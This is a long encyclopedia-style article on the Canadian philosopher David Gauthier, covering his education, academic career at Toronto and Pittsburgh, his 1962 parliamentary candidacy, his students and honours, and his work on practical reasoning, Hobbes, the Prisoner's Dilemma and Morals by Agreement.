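# The career and philosophical work of David Gauthier

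## Education, posts and honours

David Gauthier (1932–2023) was a Canadian philosopher who spent his career studying how morality, self-interest and rationality are related. He thought that a rational person who cares about her own interests often has good reason to obey moral rules even when they require her to give up an advantage. He made his fullest case in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), his best-known book among philosophers. He taught at the University of Toronto from 1958 to 1980 and at the University of Pittsburgh from 1980 until he retired in 2001.

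Two terms recur in Gauthier's work. Practical reasoning is reasoning that concludes with a judgement about what to do. Someone who sees that the last train leaves at ten and concludes that she should leave the party at half past nine has reasoned practically. Contractarianism is the view that moral or political rules are justified by an agreement that rational people would make, whether or not anyone has ever made it. Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, defended political authority in this way, and Gauthier wrote about him for more than fifty years. Gauthier also wrote at length about Jean-Jacques Rousseau, the eighteenth-century Genevan philosopher who wrote *The Social Contract*.

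In *Celebrating David Gauthier* (2022), a University of Toronto profile for his ninetieth birthday, Petra Dreiser places him in the revival of contractarian theory that began with the American philosopher John Rawls. That is broadly fair, although Gauthier's book on Hobbes, *The Logic of Leviathan* (1969), came out two years before Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*. His starting point was unusual for a moral philosopher. According to his University of Pittsburgh faculty profile, *David Gauthier*, he began from economic rationality, which is roughly the economist's picture of a person who chooses whatever best serves her preferences. Most of his colleagues began either from Immanuel Kant, for whom reason itself imposes duties, or from Aristotle's account of the good human life.

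### Education

Gauthier was born in Toronto on 10 September 1932. *David Gauthier in memoriam*, a notice published by his University of Pittsburgh colleagues after his death, traces his one great interest outside philosophy to watching Toronto's trolley cars from his pram. In later life he still followed what planners now call light rail transit.

Gauthier studied at University College in the University of Toronto, where he took an honours BA in philosophy and English in 1954. He then spent a year at Harvard and received a master's degree (AM) in 1955. At Oxford he completed a BPhil, which is a graduate degree, in 1957 and a DPhil, Oxford's doctorate, in 1961.

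Gauthier joined the Toronto department as a lecturer in 1958, after earning master's-level degrees at Harvard and Oxford. Oxford awarded him the doctorate in 1961, while he was teaching at Toronto. Short biographies tend to list all his degrees before his first post, which can give the mistaken impression that he finished the doctorate before returning home.

His first book, *Practical Reasoning*, appeared in 1963. A University of Pittsburgh notice wrongly names *The Logic of Leviathan*, published six years later, as his first book, and dates *Morals by Agreement* to 1987 instead of 1986. The department's faculty profile correctly lists *Practical Reasoning* first, but mistakenly includes a work called *Rousseau: The Social and the Solitary*. Cambridge University Press published his book on Rousseau in 2006 as *Rousseau: The Sentiment of Existence*.

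### Toronto, 1958–1980

At Toronto, Gauthier rose from lecturer to full professor, reaching that rank in 1967. He became the department's graduate secretary the same year and its chair in 1974.

Early in this period, at twenty-nine, Gauthier stood for the House of Commons in the federal election of June 1962. He was the New Democratic Party's candidate in Eglinton, a constituency in the north of Toronto. The party was social-democratic and barely a year old, and this was its first general election. It had replaced an older party of the left, the Co-operative Commonwealth Federation. Eglinton was a hard seat for a newcomer because the sitting member, Donald Fleming, was Canada's Minister of Finance, and the Liberal candidate, Mitchell Sharp, was a former deputy minister of trade.

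| Candidate | Party | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Fleming | Progressive Conservative | 18,648 | 45.5% |
| Mitchell Sharp | Liberal | 17,888 | 43.6% |
| David Gauthier | New Democratic | 4,113 | 10.0% |
| Basil Duggan | Social Credit | 341 | 0.8% |

The Canadian Elections Database's *Mitchell Sharp* has the same total for the Liberal. Fleming won by 760 votes, and the caption to a press photograph of the loser and his wife, Digital Archive Ontario's *He lost. Mitchell Sharp, former deputy minister of trade* (1962), describes a race that stayed close until the last few ballots. (The archive dates the picture to 19 January 1962, which cannot be right for an election held in June.)

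It is unclear whether Sharp would have won without Gauthier in the race, although Gauthier's vote was more than five times Fleming's margin. The Co-operative Commonwealth Federation had already drawn 2,646 votes in Eglinton in 1958, and nobody can tell how many of Gauthier's supporters would have voted Liberal, or voted at all, if he had not stood. A year later a different New Democrat took 5,151 votes there, a thousand more than Gauthier, and Sharp won by over 8,000 against a new Conservative candidate. Denis Smith's study of the 1962 campaign appeared in John Meisel's *Papers on the 1962 election* (1964), a collection by Canadian scholars.

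Gauthier did not stand in Eglinton again. As a young man he also wrote an occasional newspaper column and other pieces on public affairs. The University of Pittsburgh mentions this work briefly, without naming a newspaper or giving a date.

His main task as chair, from 1974 to 1979, was a merger that arose from the way the University of Toronto had grown. Several older colleges with religious foundations had federated with the university (Victoria College in 1890, Trinity College in 1904 and St. Michael's College, fully, in 1910) but had kept their own staffs. In fields the university called "college subjects", each college taught its own students. The University of Toronto's *The University Department of French, 1975-1993* gives an example of how separate these staffs were. When Victoria's professor of French fell seriously ill in 1897, two teachers at University College let his students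 into their classes. Victoria's governing board treated this as a favour from another college and passed a formal motion of appreciation.

When Gauthier became chair, Victoria, Trinity and St. Michael's still had their own philosophy departments, separate from the university's. The merger brought all three into the university's department, under one chair. Dreiser writes of "considerable hesitation" on the colleges' side. She doesn't give the reasons, but a small department that joins a large one plainly stands to lose some of its say over appointments and courses. She credits Gauthier's diplomacy and methodical way of working with persuading the colleges. His later colleagues in Pittsburgh also praise his "savoir faire" in the merger in their memorial notice. Both accounts are tributes, and neither includes the colleges' view. The French department's history starts in 1975, which suggests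 that philosophy was not the only subject the university was consolidating in those years.

Wayne Sumner, a younger colleague who later became a professor emeritus at Toronto, told Dreiser about a discussion group of junior staff called the Vicious Circle, late-afternoon drinks at the Faculty Club, and a general eagerness for change in the department. Gauthier and his wife Joan gave parties at their home in the Republic of Rathnelly, a Toronto neighbourhood with a joke claim to independence. Gauthier was strict with administrators and fellow professors as well as students. Sumner was grateful for this and tried to meet the same standard when he later held administrative posts.

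### Pittsburgh, 1980–2001

In 1980, after twenty-two years at Toronto, Gauthier moved to the philosophy department at the University of Pittsburgh. He had finished his term as chair the year before, which may have made it easier to leave, but neither university's account of his career includes a reason for the move.

He soon returned to administrative work at Pittsburgh, chairing the department from 1983 to 1987. In 1986, the year he published *Morals by Agreement*, the university appointed him a Distinguished Service Professor. He was also a senior research fellow at its Center for Philosophy of Science. The fellowship suited his moral philosophy, which drew heavily on game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, and on the formal theory of rational choice. He held visiting posts at UCLA, Berkeley, Princeton, Irvine and the University of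 Waterloo in Ontario.

He retired with emeritus status in 2001, and he and Joan moved back to Toronto.

### Teaching, students and Annette Baier

The fullest descriptions of Gauthier as a teacher come from former students' comments on *In Memoriam* (2023), a notice of his death on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports. People who comment on such notices usually have fond memories, and these students do too, but their descriptions are specific and cover both universities.

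Gauthier taught a graduate seminar on the theory of justice at Toronto while he was chair. One student recalled that he sat with his forehead in his hands and talked without notes, apparently into a book on the table. The student had expected him to be the hardest marker in the doctoral programme, and decades later still remembered getting an A+ from him for a paper on Rawls and Robert Nozick.

At Pittsburgh in the late 1990s, Gauthier taught a seminar in moral philosophy for first-year doctoral students. He opened each class with a thought experiment to test the reading, and always cast himself as the villain, such as a poisoner preparing a lethal mixture or Cleopatra giving orders to her slaves. The student who recalled this shared none of Gauthier's views and never felt any pressure to adopt them. Gauthier also sat in on every class that his teaching assistants taught for his courses so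 that he could give them proper comments, which the student said few other professors did. Another former assistant remembered an undergraduate ethics course in which Gauthier had the assistants dress as great philosophers and debate one another. This assistant had to play Aristotle in a toga, and said they had not yet forgiven him.

Chrisoula Andreou, now a philosopher at the University of Utah, was among the last people to write a dissertation under Gauthier at Pittsburgh. She had to live in Canada for part of that time, and Gauthier set aside some of his own time on visits to Toronto to go through her work with her. When she finished, her parents planned to drive more than ten hours from Montreal for the graduation, a large and impersonal ceremony that doctoral students seldom attended. Gauthier came too, and afterwards held a small reception for the family at his house. Andreou now regularly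 teaches his writings in her courses on practical reason, and has said that doing so helped her see why he departed so far from standard views.

Hers is the clearest case of a doctorate that Gauthier supervised, since she described the supervision herself. Brian Leiter, who runs the blog, calls Claire Finkelstein of the University of Pennsylvania a former student of Gauthier's but doesn't say what she studied with him. The University of Pittsburgh also describes Christopher Morris and Arthur Ripstein, who edited a volume of essays in Gauthier's honour, as former students. These three may have written dissertations under him or only taken a seminar. His old college says, in the University of Toronto's *Prof. David P. Gauthier*, that several of his students have become important moral, political and legal philosophers in the United States and Canada.

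Gauthier seems to have liked opposition. Students at Pittsburgh remembered him pointing out passages in his own texts that they had missed and that strengthened their case against him. One of his fiercest critics among his colleagues was Annette Baier, a New Zealand-born scholar of the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. Baier thought that moral philosophers had paid too much attention to contracts between equals and too little to trust, especially the trust of dependents such as small children. She therefore objected to Gauthier's theory, which builds morality out of bargains among self-interested adults. Their department recalled that Gauthier relished arguing with her. At the conference for Baier's retirement, one speaker joked that she had mistaken Baier's students for Gauthier's and Gauthier's for Baier's, which suggests that neither of them was training disciples.

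### Honours and last years

The Royal Society of Canada, the country's national academy of scholars, elected Gauthier a fellow in 1979, his last year as chair at Toronto. On 10 May 1983 he gave a Tanner Lecture, *The Incompleat Egoist* (Gauthier, 1983), at Stanford University, part of an endowed series on human values that several universities host. By then he was working on the ideas that went into *Morals by Agreement*.

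In 2001, as he retired, Cambridge University Press published *Practical Rationality and Preference*, the volume of essays by other philosophers that Morris and Ripstein edited. The Pittsburgh memorial notice connects the book with his seventieth birthday, although he did not turn seventy until September 2002. Friends and former students marked his eightieth birthday, in 2012, by endowing a graduate scholarship in his name. University College gave him an award in 2013, almost sixty years after he graduated from it.

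An asteroid is also named after him. According to Space Reference's *15911 Davidgauthier (1997 TL21)*, it orbits the Sun every 3.78 years and is probably between 1.2 and 2.7 kilometres across. The Royal Astronomical Society of Canada's entry, *Asteroid (15911) Davidgauthier*, consists largely of the biography from his Pittsburgh faculty profile, copied nearly word for word. University College used much of the same text, so the agreement among these pages on his dates and posts is weaker evidence than it looks, although the biographical note to the Stanford lecture confirms the main Toronto dates.

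In 2022 Oxford University Press published two collections of his essays, *Rational Deliberation* and *Hobbes and Political Contractarianism*, both edited by Susan Dimock, Finkelstein and Morris. On Friday 9 September, the day before he turned ninety, the Toronto department held an afternoon in his honour to mark his birthday and the books. The University of Toronto's announcement, *A Celebration of David Gauthier* (2022), lists all three editors on the programme, along with Sumner, Ripstein and James Allen from Toronto.

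Morris recalled in a comment on Leiter Reports that Gauthier thought a problem through at length and sat down at the typewriter only when he believed he had it right. Sometimes he was mistaken and could write nothing. At other times he wrote quickly, and Morris believed Gauthier had told him that he wrote the whole of *The Logic of Leviathan* in three months. After the 2022 collections, Gauthier started one more paper. He could no longer type, so he composed it in his head and dictated it in pieces, and he was still working on it in the last week of his life. He died on 9 November 2023, at the age of ninety-one.

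## Practical reasoning and Hobbes: the books of 1963 and 1969

In his first book Gauthier asked what kind of argument leads to a judgement about what to do, and whether moral arguments are of the same kind as self-interested ones. In his second he asked whether Hobbes had successfully based morality and government on self-interest. He moved from the first question to the second through the problem of keeping agreements. A person may have good selfish reasons to make an agreement and, once the other side has done its part, to break it.

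### *Practical Reasoning*

Gauthier's *Practical Reasoning* (1963) is a shortened version of his Oxford thesis with three added chapters. Uzan-Milofsky (2006) goes through its argument in detail in *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory*, a doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics. She names R. M. Hare's *The Language of Morals* and Kurt Baier's *The Moral Point of View* as the young Gauthier's main points of reference.

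The book relies on several distinctions, including one between judging what to do and deciding to do it. Someone who judges that she ought to see a dentist may go to the cinema instead. Gauthier explained this gap by separating reasons, which support the judgement, from motives, which settle the decision. An action is rational, in his sense, when the agent's motives match her reasons.

He also distinguished deliberation from practical reasoning. Deliberation is the psychological process by which someone makes up her mind, while practical reasoning is an argument, with premises and a conclusion that other people can check. If a person deliberates at length but overlooks an obvious consequence and acts foolishly, her action is reasoned but not reasonable. A good deed done on impulse is reasonable even though the person did not deliberate.

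"You ought to do this" can mean that it is in your interest or that it is your duty. A prudential judgement depends on the agent's own purposes and desires. By Gauthier's rough test, a moral judgement depends only on the nature of the act, whatever the agent wants. He admitted that some judgements are hard to sort this way.

His main argument was that prudential and moral reasoning nevertheless have the same form:

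1. Practical reasoning ends in a judgement about what to do, so at least one premise must state a reason for acting.
2. Nothing can be a reason for acting unless it is capable of moving somebody to act, and people act deliberately for the sake of things they want. At least one premise must therefore concern a want.
3. In prudential reasoning, the wants are the agent's own, including those she can foresee having later.
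4. In moral reasoning, the wants are those of everyone concerned.

Gauthier used "want" broadly. A person can want any state of affairs, even one that has nothing to do with her.

Suppose that Ruth's neighbour Tom is moving to the next street and has asked her to help carry his furniture on Saturday. She wants to paint her kitchen, but she also knows that she will want someone to feed her cat in August, and that Tom will do it if she helps him now. She can put off the painting, but not feeding the cat. Ruth is strong enough to lift a sofa and has no other plans, so she concludes that she ought to help. This is prudential reasoning. It starts from her wants, compares them, adds facts about her situation and ends with a judgement.

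If Tom were moving abroad, he could not feed the cat, and by the same kind of reasoning Ruth would conclude that she should paint her kitchen instead of helping him. In a moral argument, she would still count her wish to paint, but she would also count Tom's wish to be out before his lease ends at six and the next tenant's wish to move in. Waiting a week to paint would matter little to Ruth, whereas Tom could lose his deposit. She therefore concludes again that she ought to help, by the same steps but from a larger set of wants. She has to consider only the relevant wants of the people whose points of view matter in the situation, not the wants of all humanity, because Gauthier required that a human being be able to carry out the reasoning.

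It is much harder to explain why Tom's want should give Ruth a reason at all. Part of Gauthier's answer was that people need one another's help and must make others willing to give it. That explains Ruth's reason while Tom lives nearby, but not once he has moved abroad. Uzan-Milofsky raises the similar case of helping a blind stranger across the road when the stranger will probably never return the favour.

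Gauthier's more ambitious answer was that a reason need not move the person who has it, so long as it can move "someone, at some time". His treatment of future desires lends this some support, since it implies that a desire can give someone a reason without moving her now. Ruth feels no desire for a cat-sitter in February, but the desire she will have in August already gives her a reason to act.

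This removes one objection to counting Tom's wants, but does not show that Ruth must count them. Her need for a cat-sitter in August will be her own, and a person can plan carefully for her own future without caring about her neighbour's. Even if every reason rests on somebody's want, it does not follow that everybody's wants are reasons for everybody else. If a burglar wants Ruth's laptop, it would be odd to say that this gives her even a slight reason to leave a window open. Gauthier could reply that Ruth does not have to consider the burglar's point of view, but then something other than wants decides whose wants count.

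Uzan-Milofsky also judges the attempt unsuccessful, and notes that it blurs Gauthier's distinction between prudence and morality. Part of Gauthier's rough test still holds, since Tom's wants do not depend on Ruth's will. But a judgement based on what Tom and the next tenant want cannot depend only on the nature of the act.

Gauthier also suggested in the book that people might instead derive moral principles from prudential grounds, as general judgements about how to act. Ruth would then need only a selfish reason to accept a principle that protects Tom's wants, and would not have to treat those wants as reasons from the outset. Gauthier went on to work on this idea for most of his career.

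### From obligation to Hobbes

Obligations were hard to explain with a theory of reasons based on wants, because people often have to keep a promise when they no longer want to. Gauthier agreed with the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe that the modern language of duty and obligation is left over from Christian ethics, which treated morality as God's law. He needed an account of obligation without a lawgiver, and found the beginnings of one in Hobbes, who held that people create their own obligations by committing themselves, and do so because it benefits them.

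If Tom agrees to paint Ruth's kitchen on Saturday in return for her carrying his furniture on Sunday, both expect to gain. But by Sunday Ruth already has the benefit that led her to agree, and carrying the furniture will not add to it.

Hobbes's remedy was a sovereign, a ruler or assembly with the power to punish people who break their agreements. Near the end of *Practical Reasoning*, Gauthier objected that this remedy makes the agreement irrelevant. If Ruth carries the sofa because she fears punishment, her promise no longer explains why she does it. He concluded that self-interest can lead people to take on obligations, but that these must then supply "independent, moral reasons for acting". He did not yet have an account of where such reasons come from.

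Gauthier was already lecturing in Toronto when he received his doctorate. Uzan-Milofsky's claim that he stayed in Oxford after finishing his thesis, and probably became interested in Hobbes there, therefore cannot be right as it stands.

### *The Logic of Leviathan*

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes asked his readers to imagine people without a government, a condition that philosophers call the state of nature. These people are roughly equal, because even the strongest has to sleep and others can combine against him. Goods are scarce, everyone wants above all to stay alive, and the safest policy is to attack before others do, which leads to a war of everyone against everyone.

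In this condition each person has what Hobbes called the right of nature, the liberty to do whatever she judges necessary to preserve herself. In *Hobbes on authorization*, notes from a seminar at Pomona College, Green distinguishes a liberty, which is the absence of an obligation, from a claim, which puts someone else under an obligation. The right of nature is a liberty, so it puts no one else under an obligation. If one loaf is left, you may take it and I may try to stop you, and neither of us wrongs the other.

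Hobbes's laws of nature are rules for staying alive that people discover by reason. He listed nineteen in the main chapters on the subject, and the argument depends on three of them. The first is that people must seek peace when they have some hope of getting it, and may otherwise use every advantage of war. The second is that they must be willing to give up their right to all things if others will do the same. The third is that they must keep their covenants, which are agreements that at least one side has yet to carry out.

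Gauthier defined each of Hobbes's moral concepts twice. The formal definitions leave out Hobbes's theory of human psychology, and the material definitions bring it in. *Hobbes's Moral Theory* (2010), a series of blog posts about the book, sets out the formal ones:

| Concept | Formal definition |
|---|---|
| A has a natural right to do X | A's doing X is initially in accordance with right reason |
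| Law of nature | A precept laying down what right reason requires |
| A is obliged not to do X | A has given up the natural right to do X |
| X is a just act | X does not involve breaking a covenant |

"Initially" means before the social contract. The four definitions leave open what right reason requires, so a reader who thought it requires kindness could accept them all. But Hobbes regarded human beings as engines that keep themselves running, and thought an action reasonable when it serves the agent's ends, of which survival is the most basic. With this psychology added, "A has a natural right to do X" means little more than "X helps to keep A alive."

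Gauthier thought Hobbes's premises too strong, because survival is one motive among several and an action can be reasonable without serving the agent's own ends. Hobbes concluded that a rational person will do whatever is necessary for survival. Gauthier would conclude only that people very probably have some reason to do it, which other reasons may outweigh.

The psychology also causes trouble for obligation. By the formal definition, Ruth has an obligation as soon as she gives up her right to stay at home on Sunday. But if it is reasonable for her to do only what serves her own ends, she has no reason to honour the obligation when it stops serving them. Uzan-Milofsky describes the resulting dilemma as one in which Hobbes needs the psychology to get from his moral concepts to his politics, but the psychology leaves nothing distinctively moral about those concepts.

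Herbert (1975), in *The Issue of Validity in Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy*, pairs Gauthier with Howard Warrender, an earlier interpreter who also wanted to detach Hobbes's moral theory from his psychology. Both thought that Hobbes's egoism made his moral theory invalid. Warrender tried to save the theory by resting it on Hobbes's theology, whereas Gauthier relied on the logic of the concepts.

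### Authorization and punishment

Gauthier took obligation to be Hobbes's basic moral concept and authorization his basic political one. In Hobbes, authorization is the act by which subjects make the sovereign's acts count as their own. It was a late addition to his thought. Orwin (1975) points out in *On the Sovereign Authorization* that it appears only in *Leviathan*.

Gauthier argued that authorization replaced a weaker theory, which he called the initial theory. On the initial theory, subjects create a sovereign by giving up their right to resist him. He keeps the right of nature that everyone had before, but receives nothing new from them. Under authorization, he can act on his subjects' rights as well as his own. Hobbes's covenant contains both ideas, since each subject declares, in the wording that Pomona College's *Political Philosophy Spring 2019* reproduces, "I authorise and give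 up my right of governing myself, to this man".

Punishment is hard to fit into this theory. Hobbes held that nobody can give up the right to defend himself against violence, even when the violence is lawful. Schrock (1991) writes in *The Rights To Punish and Resist Punishment in Hobbes's Leviathan* that Hobbes was the first political thinker to grant a guilty subject the right to resist lawful punishment, and that this caused a crisis in his theory.

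In Gauthier's version of the problem, authorization lets the sovereign act on his subjects' rights, but subjects have no right to harm themselves. They therefore cannot authorize him to punish them, since punishment harms them. Gauthier thought that Hobbes saw this and fell back on the initial theory, in which the sovereign punishes by his own right of nature while everyone else stands aside. That would explain why only the sovereign may punish, but it leaves one of a government's central powers outside the theory of authorization. Gauthier proposed a repair that Hobbes could have adopted, in which each subject authorizes the sovereign to punish all the others. The sovereign could then punish Ruth, for example, by acting on Tom's right rather than hers.

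Michael Green, who wrote the Pomona seminar notes, admires the book. In *Gauthier on Hobbes* (2014), he remarks that its account of authorization was so persuasive that scholars have forgotten it is an interpretation. He still rejects the account. In his view, authorizing someone can also mean taking ownership of what he does, without lending him any right. If Ruth owns the sovereign's acts in this sense, she cannot complain that her punishment is unjust, though she may still resist it.

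Green raises two further objections in Pomona College's *Punishment, the critics* (2013). First, the sovereign already has an unlimited right of nature, so it is unclear what he gains by acting on Tom's right. Second, Hobbes thought it important that subjects authorize their own punishment. He held, for example, that the biblical King David did no injustice to his loyal soldier Uriah by sending him to die, because Uriah had authorized the king's acts.

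The example of Uriah is a problem for Gauthier's repair. Gauthier offered the repair as something Hobbes could have said, but it was supposed to fit the rest of Hobbes's theory, and on this point it does not. In a later essay, *Hobbes on Sovereign Authority*, Gauthier himself held that Hobbes both asserts and denies that a person can authorize his own punishment.

### The Foole

In chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes gave the argument for breaking covenants to a character he called the Foole. The Foole accepts that covenants exist and that people call it unjust to break them. He asks whether injustice might sometimes be reasonable, given that reason requires each person to pursue his own good. The question is most pressing when one side has already done its part, as Tom has when he finishes painting the kitchen.

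Hobbes replied that a person should judge a choice by what she could expect when she made it. Breaking a covenant may turn out well, but only by luck. Nobody can survive alone in a state of war, and people who need allies will not knowingly accept one who breaks covenants. If they do accept her, they have made a mistake that she could not reasonably have counted on. Gauthier summed up the reply by saying that breaking a covenant "cannot be expected to be advantageous", although it sometimes is.

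The reply is strongest for small bands where everyone is watching and exile means death. It is weaker in a large society, as Uzan-Milofsky objects, because many breaches go unnoticed. Suppose a breach gains someone 100 but carries a one-in-twenty chance of exposure, which would make her lose 1,000. The expected loss is 50, so the Foole comes out 50 ahead on average without relying on anything unlikely.

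In 1969 Gauthier thought that Hobbes's reply only partly succeeded. It gave people who reason correctly a motive to keep their covenants, but people also act from anger, greed and bad reasoning, and somebody who has to perform first needs to know what the other person will actually do. To provide that assurance, Hobbes needed a sovereign who could threaten enough force to make any breach a net loss. But as Gauthier had already pointed out in 1963, people then obey out of fear and not because they agreed to.

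Gauthier concluded that Hobbes's theory fails. Oxford University Press's description of the 1979 paperback of his *Logic of Leviathan* summarizes the reasoning. Hobbes wanted to justify a government with unlimited authority. He needed to assume unlimited individualism, in which no one owes anything to anyone except by her own choice and for her own good, because a weaker premise would have justified only a limited government. But unlimited individualism leads to anarchy, since a sovereign needs soldiers and constables, who will also obey only as long as it suits them. Gauthier still valued the theory for its concepts of obligation and authorization, and he thought it important that Hobbes had relied neither on people's goodwill nor on institutions to keep power in check.

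### The change of mind

Over the next ten years Gauthier gradually came to think that Hobbes had done better than this. In a 1975 essay he still wrote that force, not reason, keeps Hobbes's people in society. Two years later, in "The Social Contract as Ideology", he pointed to a passage in which Hobbes compares people who insist on their own judgement to a card player who ignores the trump suit that was turned up and keeps treating his longest suit as trumps. Gauthier took this to mean that society needs a common standard of reason, a need he thought Hobbes had seen but failed to meet.

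In "Thomas Hobbes: Moral Theorist" (1979) he argued that Hobbes had met it after all. If a rational person always does what is best for herself, then either keeping covenants is best for her, in which case morality does not constrain her, or it is not, in which case morality is irrational. On Gauthier's new reading, Hobbes escapes this dilemma because people who leave the state of nature give up both their right to all things and their private judgement about what is reasonable. They accept in place of that judgement a shared standard that aims at peace and that the sovereign interprets. By that standard it is reasonable to keep covenants even when breaking them would benefit them more. The Foole's mistake is to go on using his private judgement after he has agreed to give it up.

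Gauthier's disagreement with his 1969 book is narrower than it first appears. He now distinguished between having a reason to keep a covenant and being moved to keep it. He still thought that Hobbes needed force to move people, but no longer thought that Hobbes needed it to give them a reason. The resulting morality is minimal, since it requires only the restraint that benefits everyone, but it can hold among people who take no interest in one another's welfare.

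Uzan-Milofsky connects the new reading with Gauthier's own work in the 1970s on constrained maximization, the idea that it can be rational to cooperate even when one would gain more by defecting. Gauthier may have found in Hobbes what he had just worked out for himself. Under the new reading, the Foole can still object. Ruth accepted the shared standard because it served her interests, but on Sunday, with her kitchen painted, dropping it would serve them. To answer her, Gauthier had to show that a person who reasons from self-interest has grounds both to give up her private standard and to keep to the shared one afterwards.

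## The Prisoner's Dilemma and Morals by Agreement

In the preface to *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier traced the book to a November afternoon in Los Angeles when he first saw the Prisoner's Dilemma. The year was probably 1965, according to a note in his Stanford lecture, "The Incompleat Egoist". He had read a paper at UCLA on Kurt Baier's idea that moral reasons overrule self-interest wherever everyone would suffer if everyone followed self-interest. Gauthier recalled that he had buried the problem in "a labyrinth of words". The philosopher Howard Sobel took him aside, sketched a small table and told him he was talking about the Prisoner's Dilemma.

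In Gauthier's telling, the prisoners are Jack and Zack, and each must decide whether to confess without being able to influence the other. If only one confesses, he gets the lightest sentence and the other gets the maximum. If both confess, both get heavy sentences, though short of the maximum. If neither does, both get sentences slightly above the lightest. On a scale from 0 for the worst result to 1 for the best, with Jack's payoff first, the possibilities are:

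| | Zack keeps silent | Zack confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Jack keeps silent** | 2/3, 2/3 | 0, 1 |
| **Jack confesses** | 1, 0 | 1/3, 1/3 |

If Zack keeps silent, Jack gets 1 by confessing and 2/3 by keeping silent. If Zack confesses, Jack gets 1/3 by confessing and 0 by keeping silent. Jack therefore does better by confessing whatever Zack does, and the same is true for Zack. So both confess and get 1/3 each, although each would have got 2/3 if both had kept silent. In the general form of the dilemma, silence is cooperation and confession is defection.

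Game theorists call an outcome an equilibrium when nobody can do better by changing only her own choice. They call it optimal when nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. Mutual confession is the only equilibrium in the table and also the only outcome that is not optimal. Such cases are common. *Practical Rationality and Preference*, the volume of essays for Gauthier, gives the example of parents who buy large cars to protect their children from other parents' large cars.

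### From "Morality and Advantage" to the Stanford lecture

Gauthier first used the dilemma to explain how morality could benefit everyone and still require a real sacrifice from each person who obeys it. In *Morality and Advantage*, Gauthier (1967) imagined two rival nations that agree to disarm. Each benefits from the other's disarmament but not from its own. If each can observe the other, a prudent government keeps the pact, because cheating would restart the arms race. If each can hide weapons, it does better to hide them whatever the other does. Both therefore cheat, and both end up worse off than if they had kept their word. Similarly, everyone may gain from a general practice of telling the truth, even though it requires people to be truthful when a lie would benefit them and nobody would find out.

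Gauthier argued that everyone does better if all are moral than if all are merely prudent, but that each individual does better still by being prudent. He concluded that anyone who wants a non-moral reason to be moral "cannot have it".

In the paper, Gauthier also described a "prudent but trustworthy man" who could escape the dilemma. The man keeps an agreement as long as he is better off with it than without it, even when he could gain more by cheating. If one nation invented a missile defence that made it better off without the pact, a prudent but trustworthy government would abandon the pact, whereas a fully trustworthy one would not. Such a man also has no concern with fairness, since a pact can benefit both sides while giving one of them nearly all the gain. Gauthier still had to explain why a self-interested person would become trustworthy, and how people should divide what they gain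 by cooperating.

Gauthier had an answer to the first problem by the mid-1970s. In *Reason and Maximization*, Gauthier (1975) argued that economists are right to equate rational activity with maximizing activity only when people act independently. A straightforward maximizer always picks the act with the best expected result for herself. Where people can agree on a joint course of action, she will see, if she reflects on how she chooses, that she is losing opportunities. Gauthier argued that she would then choose to become a constrained maximizer, who is disposed to cooperate with others she expects to cooperate, even where defecting would benefit her more. He reasoned that a constrained maximizer must expect to do better, because only she has any chance of making and carrying out certain beneficial agreements. This does not follow, because a cheat may take advantage of her.

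In his 1983 Stanford lecture, he turned the argument against egoism. He distinguished parametric choice, in which a person treats her surroundings as fixed, from strategic choice, in which other people adjust their choices to hers. Strategic choice can seem to make egoism inconsistent. Jane wants to go to Ann's party only if Brian stays away, and Brian wants to go only if Jane is there. Whatever they do, one of them would have done better to choose differently. Gauthier found a partial remedy in John Nash's proof that every game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium if the players may leave their choices to chance. With the values he assigned to the outcomes, Jane should go with a probability of 2/7 and Brian with a probability of 3/5. Neither can then expect to gain by changing only their own probability. He thought a more complicated three-player game still posed a problem,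 but drew no firm conclusion from it.

He was more confident that egoism is self-defeating. Suppose each of ten people can pay $5 to provide a $1 benefit to everyone in the group, including themselves. If all ten pay, each receives $10 in benefits for $5. But each payment returns only $1 to the person who makes it, so if all ten are egoists, nobody pays and nobody benefits.

An egoist can reply that the others are to blame, since he did the best he could given what they did. Gauthier accepted that this was true of each separate choice, but answered that other people respond to the egoist's way of choosing. Those who cooperate only with cooperators will not cooperate with him, so he makes the most of worse opportunities. Becoming a cooperator is therefore "the egoist's last act as an egoist". Unlike Hobbes's answer to the Foole, this argument does not depend on reputation. It applies even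 to someone who faces such a choice only once, provided others can tell what sort of person she is.

The lecture also contrasts Gauthier with Rawls. Gauthier's people know who they are and bargain, whereas Rawls's choose principles of justice behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides their talents and interests from them, so they have nothing to bargain about. In *Rationality Triumphant*, Kavka considers Gauthier's aims more ambitious than Rawls's, because Rawls came to deny that he was deriving a timeless account of justice from the theory of rational choice.

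### Value, markets and the starting point

*Morals by Agreement* (Gauthier, 1986) sets out the whole theory. It begins with value, which Gauthier took to be a measure of a person's considered preferences, roughly those that survive experience and reflection. Value in this sense is always value for someone. He had used the example of a nuclear waste site in the Stanford lecture. If he would be safer with the waste in the Antarctic than in Allegheny County, where Pittsburgh is, he has a reason to prefer the Antarctic. Someone whose safety does not depend on the choice does not share that reason.

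In 1963 Gauthier hoped that one person's want could give another person a reason to act. By the 1980s he had given up this hope, and he held that a person's reason for helping someone else had to come from the helper's own preferences.

Gauthier (1982), in *No Need for Morality*, argued that self-interested people would not need morality in a perfectly competitive market. In such a market, people own their labour and goods and use them freely. No two people can consume the same good, and traders do not care how well their trading partners do. No transaction helps or harms an outsider. Economists have proved that under these conditions every equilibrium is optimal, so people who seek only their own gain never end up like Jack and Zack. Gauthier called the perfect market a "morally free zone" and thought of morality as arising from market failure. A factory owner who pollutes the air, for instance,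 does not pay for the harm to the neighbours and so pollutes too much.

Even a perfect market needs some rules before trading starts, because it presupposes that people own what they bring to it. Gauthier's rule was the Lockean proviso, which forbids people to better their position by worsening another's through interaction. He adapted it from Robert Nozick's reading of John Locke, who held that people could take land from the common stock if they left "enough, and as good" for others.

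The proviso also determines where bargaining starts. The economist James Buchanan would have started from what people have when they do not cooperate, including what they have seized from one another. The game theorist John Harsanyi would have started from what would happen if the parties carried out their threats. Gauthier rejected both because he wanted people to keep the agreement willingly, and someone who has been robbed has little reason to keep terms that reward the robber once the threat is gone.

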